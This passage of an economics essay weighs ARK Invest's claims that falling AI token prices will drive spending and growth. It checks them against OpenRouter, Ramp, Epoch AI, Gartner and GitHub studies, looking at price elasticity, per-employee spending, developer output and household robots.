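All of these estimates assume that two models with the same score are equally useful. Zhu tested part of that assumption and found that six of nine benchmarks behaved differently for newer models than for older ones. This could happen if test questions had leaked into training data, though Zhu notes that models from different years also differ in other ways. Removing the six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the estimated annual price decline from between 40% and 59%, depending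 on the statistical method, to about 30%. This suggests that benchmarks can exaggerate the price decline even when they rank models correctly, although the change was too uncertain to establish with the method Zhu had chosen in advance.

Distilled models raise a similar problem. Epoch AI notes that they tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. If a company switches to a distilled model with the same score at a tenth of the price, the new model may fail on unusual documents that the benchmark didn't include.

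*Cost-of-Pass* includes the cost of failed attempts by measuring the expected cost of getting one correct solution. A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time therefore costs 20 cents per correct solution. By that measure, according to Gundlach and colleagues, costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. The measure works only when someone can recognize the right answer. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, a reader named Mira objected that real work also needs retries, checking and a person to sign it off, and expected the full cost to fall much more slowly.

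Another reader, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the decline investors had paid for, since AI companies have sold access at a loss to win customers. List prices don't show this. The best partial check is the price of open-weight models, because a hosting company with many rivals has less to gain from selling below cost for years. Those prices still fell more than 4-fold a year in the MIT data, so subsidies are unlikely to explain most of the decline. Subsidies could explain some of the much steeper fall in proprietary model prices, and buyers would lose that part of the saving if investors stopped funding it.

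## What buyers use and pay, and what follows for the economy

ARK's argument holds only if buyers use so much more AI as prices fall that their total spending on it rises. ARK's main evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach many companies' models through one connection. According to Soja's May post for ARK, the number of tokens OpenRouter handled each week rose 25-fold between December 2024 and the end of 2025, then tripled in the first few months of 2026.

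### What the growth in usage shows

In ARK Invest's infrastructure talk, Downing cited both the 25-fold rise in tokens and a 99% price decline, and said that falling costs make the market larger. But buying 25 times the tokens at 1% of the old price would cut spending to a quarter of its old level. With that rise in tokens, spending grows only if the price stays above 4% of its old level. At 10%, the slow end of Soja's range, spending rises 2.5-fold.

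If price alone had caused the extra usage, the price elasticity would be 0.7 (ln 25 ÷ ln 100) for the 99% decline and 1.4 (ln 25 ÷ ln 10) for a 90% decline. Total spending grows as prices fall only when the elasticity is above 1.

Both sums assume that buyers stay with last year's level of capability, so neither describes an actual bill. Many buyers move to newer models, whose prices have stayed roughly flat, and their bills grow about as fast as their token use. But OpenRouter's customers seem to favour cheap models. The investor Tunguz found in *model release exhaustion* that 84% of tokens there came from models below the state of the art, and that the six most popular of these cost 2.5% as much as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

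But OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that only 3.6% of businesses on its payments platform use such routing services. Usage has grown more slowly across the whole market. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that token usage is growing about 10-fold a year, both at Google and across all providers. At that pace, a 90% annual fall in the average price would leave total spending unchanged.

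Soja acknowledged that some of the growth is also a response to better models, and Downing credited the arrival of AI in everyday products. Rising usage alone therefore doesn't show how strongly buyers respond to price. A better test would compare usage of a single model before and after a price cut, such as OpenAI's July cut to GPT-5.6 Luna.

The amount of work each token represents also varies. Epoch AI models a typical coding agent's request as 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 of output, because an agent keeps rereading files and its own earlier steps. Some usage has also been waste. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) reports that Amazon shut down an internal ranking of token use after employees ran throwaway tasks to raise their rank.

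### What businesses pay

Ramp sells company cards and bill-payment software, so it can see what its customers spend. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* describes the data as aggregated payments from more than 70,000 American businesses. The sample is less weighted towards technology companies and start-ups than OpenRouter's, but it covers only Ramp's customers.

The data for 2025 support ARK's claim that spending rose. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that businesses' average monthly spending on tokens grew 13-fold from January 2025 to January 2026. If those businesses had increased their usage 25-fold, like OpenRouter's customers, their average price per token would have fallen by about half. The two groups differ, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the average price paid fell far less than 90%.

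In 2026, prices paid fell faster and spending grew more slowly. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that the average price Ramp's customers paid dropped from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in September, a 41% fall in six months, though March was the year's peak. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, attributed the drop to developers cutting their prices and customers switching to cheaper models. Some companies had made a mid-priced model the default for their staff. The share of tokens going to frontier models fell from 53% in early August to 45% in September.

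Even $0.68 is well below the list prices of frontier models, such as GPT-5.5's price of about $5 per million input tokens. Since frontier models still handled almost half the tokens, providers must have billed much of the volume at a discount, probably the one for input a model has recently processed. Ramp's average can therefore fall when agents reread more text, even if no list price changes.

Prices kept falling into the autumn. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reported a 21% drop in the average price within a month, while businesses' spending on tokens in October rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. If the price and spending figures cover the same period, token volume grew by more than a quarter, just enough to offset the lower price, which implies an apparent elasticity of slightly more than 1. Total AI spending reached a new peak in October, only 1.65%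 above September's level. This growth was much weaker than in 2025, even though the prices businesses paid were falling faster.

Spending is also very uneven. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. In October, the top 1% spent $10,200 per employee per month, while the median firm spent $16.32, less than one $20 ChatGPT subscription. Both figures have risen since June, when the median was $11.38 (Dina 2026, *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month*). A majority of the businesses in Ramp's data now pay for AI, but most of them use little of it.

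Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, expects bills to keep rising even as costs fall. It forecasts that running a model with one trillion parameters will cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. That is a decline of about 37% a year, much slower than the 5- to 10-fold annual declines measured for a fixed capability. The difference is largely because Gartner holds model size constant, which excludes the savings from smaller models. Gartner also expects providers to keep part of the saving, and estimates that agents use 5 to 30 times more tokens per task than a standard chatbot. Even if a provider passed on a full 90% cut, a task that had cost $1 with a chatbot would cost between 50 cents and $3 with an agent.

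Epoch AI sees another reason why frontier prices might not fall. In May 2026, it estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year while demand was growing roughly 10-fold, so it expected large models to become more expensive. Ramp's average has fallen since then, but that can happen even as the best models become scarcer, if enough customers switch to cheaper ones.

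### Whether models become a commodity

A steep price decline is good for buyers and potentially bad for the companies that sell models. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans compares AI models with mobile data. Traffic on mobile networks grew by several orders of magnitude over 20 years, and the industry now earns about a trillion dollars a year, but the operators' share prices stayed flat because other companies captured the value. Evans thinks AI is heading the same way, because several developers sell frontier models of similar ability and nothing yet stops customers from switching between them, though he stresses that nobody can know the outcome yet.

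ARK replies that only older capabilities become a commodity, while businesses keep paying for the most advanced ones. In the ARK Invest post, Soja adds that the lasting value lies in what he calls the harness, the software that connects a model to tools and company data and builds it into people's daily work. He names Anthropic's Claude Cowork, Palantir's platform and the coding tool Cursor as products that customers would find hard to remove.

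The evidence so far mostly supports the claim about frontier demand. Kharazian found that frontier models accounted for 69.5% of businesses' spending in October, slightly more than the month before. But he expects SpaceXAI, whose share of paying businesses rose 2.2 points in a month to 6.3%, to put more price pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. He also doubts that customer service, the fastest-growing new use, needs the most expensive models.

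The claim about the harness is close to Evans's own view that the value will go to what companies build on top of models. If he is right, cheap AI could still spread through the economy as ARK expects, and a company like Palantir could profit from it, but model developers would make poor investments.

### What ChatGPT and agents are worth

ARK's case for productivity starts with the value of the time ChatGPT saves. In ARK Invest's productivity talk, Soja cited an OpenAI study suggesting that the average knowledge worker who uses ChatGPT saves about 50 minutes a day, after adjusting for tasks the model gets wrong. At an average wage of $56 an hour, that time is worth $47 a day, so a $20 monthly subscription pays for itself in about half a day.

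The arithmetic is right, but cheaper tokens account for almost none of the gain. Soja said that subscription prices had "largely stayed consistent" while the models got better. The time saved over 21 working days is worth about $980, so halving the subscription price would raise the net gain by only 1%.

The 50-minute figure also comes from the company that sells the product. Fisher (2025), in *Everybody's using AI. So why isn't productivity budging?*, reported a National Bureau of Economic Research survey that found a saving of 2.8% of working time, or about 13 minutes a day. That would be worth $12.50 a day, which would still cover the subscription within two days, but the gain to the economy would be only about a quarter as large as ARK's. The survey predates the agents of 2026, so the saving may now be higher.

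Token prices matter much more for heavy users of agents. If an hour of an employee's time is worth $56, a firm spending $10,200 per employee per month breaks even only if agents save each person 182 hours a month, or almost nine hours a working day. Such firms employ many engineers who earn more than that, and agents can also do work that nobody would otherwise have had time for. But at that level of spending, as ARK argues, a tenfold price cut could decide whether an agent is worth using. Axios reported that Uber capped its employees' usage after spending its annual budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in four months. One Uber executive saw no clear link between the tokens and more useful features for customers.

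Most agents still seem to work under supervision, rather than continuously and unattended as many investors expect. If they ran around the clock, businesses' token use would stay high at weekends. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share of weekly tokens fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments. The decline could partly reflect adoption by more conventional businesses, and an agent started on a weekday may still work alone for hours.

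### From more code to more software

Software development is the best place to look for an effect on output, since engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the 180% increase came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases, according to a summary by MIT Sloan. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise.

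Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. An invented example shows how strong this limit is. If AI effort A and human effort H have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½A^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3).

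With A and H both at 1, output is 1. Raising A by 180%, to 2.8, raises output to only 1.24. Even with unlimited AI effort, output would not exceed 1.26 unless people also completed more of their part of the work.

This is a serious problem for the argument that cheap tokens will lead to fast growth, because people would still be the bottleneck even if tokens were free. The study's estimate is based on tools so far and may not hold for later ones. Better agents might remove the bottleneck by taking over review, testing and decisions about what to build, but the growth would then come more from improved capability than from lower prices.

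### Software spending and jobs

ARK expects businesses to spend far more on software as AI takes over parts of office work. Lloyds Bank's summary of the report puts current global spending at about $1.4 trillion a year, after a decade of 14% annual growth. ARK forecasts growth of between 19% and 56% a year. Compounding these rates over five years gives its range for 2030:

| Growth per year | Spending in 2030 |
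|---|---|
| 14% (past trend) | $2.7 trillion |
| 19% (ARK's low case) | $3.3 trillion |
| 37.5% (midpoint) | $6.9 trillion |
| 56% (ARK's high case) | $13 trillion |

The low case is only slightly above the existing trend, while the high case is almost five times the trend. The range is so wide that either a modest improvement or a transformation of the industry would count as a success. In the talk, Soja used a figure of "almost 7 trillion" for accelerated adoption, which matches the midpoint.

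In that scenario, ARK Invest still assumes that the number of knowledge workers will keep growing by more than 3% a year, down from about 6% historically. Five years at 3% would add 16% to the workforce, compared with 34% at the old rate. If past trends continue, ARK expects knowledge workers' total wages to rise from about $30 trillion to more than $45 trillion by 2030. Accelerated adoption would divert part of that increase to software.

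Evidence from individual firms is consistent with continued hiring. Kharazian (2026), in *Does AI eliminate jobs?*, combined Ramp's payment data with Revelio Labs' workforce records for more than 21,000 American firms. Firms that spent heavily on AI increased their headcount by about 10% in the two years after adopting it, and their entry-level headcount by 12%. Firms that spent less saw no statistically significant change. The heavy spenders were already growing faster and were more likely to have venture capital funding, so some of their growth might have happened without AI. They may also have taken customers and staff from competitors, in which case total employment could fall while theirs rises.

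### Winton's forecast of 7% growth

In ARK Invest's growth talk, Winton forecast that real growth would average more than 7% a year over the second half of this decade, up from roughly 3% over the previous 125 years. Erdscribe's *ARK Big Ideas 2026*, a summary of the report, gives the figure as 7.3%, compared with an International Monetary Fund forecast of 3.1%. After five years of growth at 7.3%, the world economy would be about 22% larger than under the IMF's forecast.

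Cheaper inference is only a small part of Winton's case for accelerating economic growth. He describes AI as the "central dynamo" of the acceleration, but most of the growth in his account comes through physical investment and machines. Money goes into data centres, software and robotaxis, and earns better returns than before. Robotaxis and household robots then free people's time by turning unpaid driving and housework into paid services, which count towards GDP.

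Investment is the best-supported part of ARK's growth forecast. According to Erdscribe's summary, it directly adds 1.9 percentage points a year to the forecast. Epoch AI cites an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment contributed about 1 point to American growth in the first three quarters of 2025. Adding ARK's 1.9 points to the IMF's 3.1% gives 5%, so more than 2 points of ARK's forecast must come from other sources.

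Winton's most detailed example is a household robot. The average American homeowner now pays about $2,600 a year for help around the house, and he estimates that a robot would raise the household's contribution to GDP to about $60,000. Winton called this an increase of more than 30-fold, though the two figures give 23-fold. Half of the $60,000 is the value of the labour time the robot would free, which would add to GDP only if people spent that time on paid work. Only $7,000 is for chores that nobody would otherwise have done.

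Winton estimated that if 80% of households bought a robot within five years, growth would rise from 2–3% a year to 5–6%. His arithmetic is plausible given his assumptions. The United States has about 130 million households, so adoption on that scale would add roughly $6 trillion a year, or a fifth of the country's GDP. But Winton expects the investment in humanoid robots to come in the 2030s, and ARK Invest projected in a July 2026 post that Tesla's robot could match human performance by the end of the decade. So household robots can contribute little to average growth before 2030.

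That leaves robotaxis to provide much of the remaining growth, from a very small base. In another post, from April 2026, ARK Invest estimated that 24 million of them could cover all the miles Americans drive in cities. Waymo, the leader in commercial driverless miles, had about 3,000.
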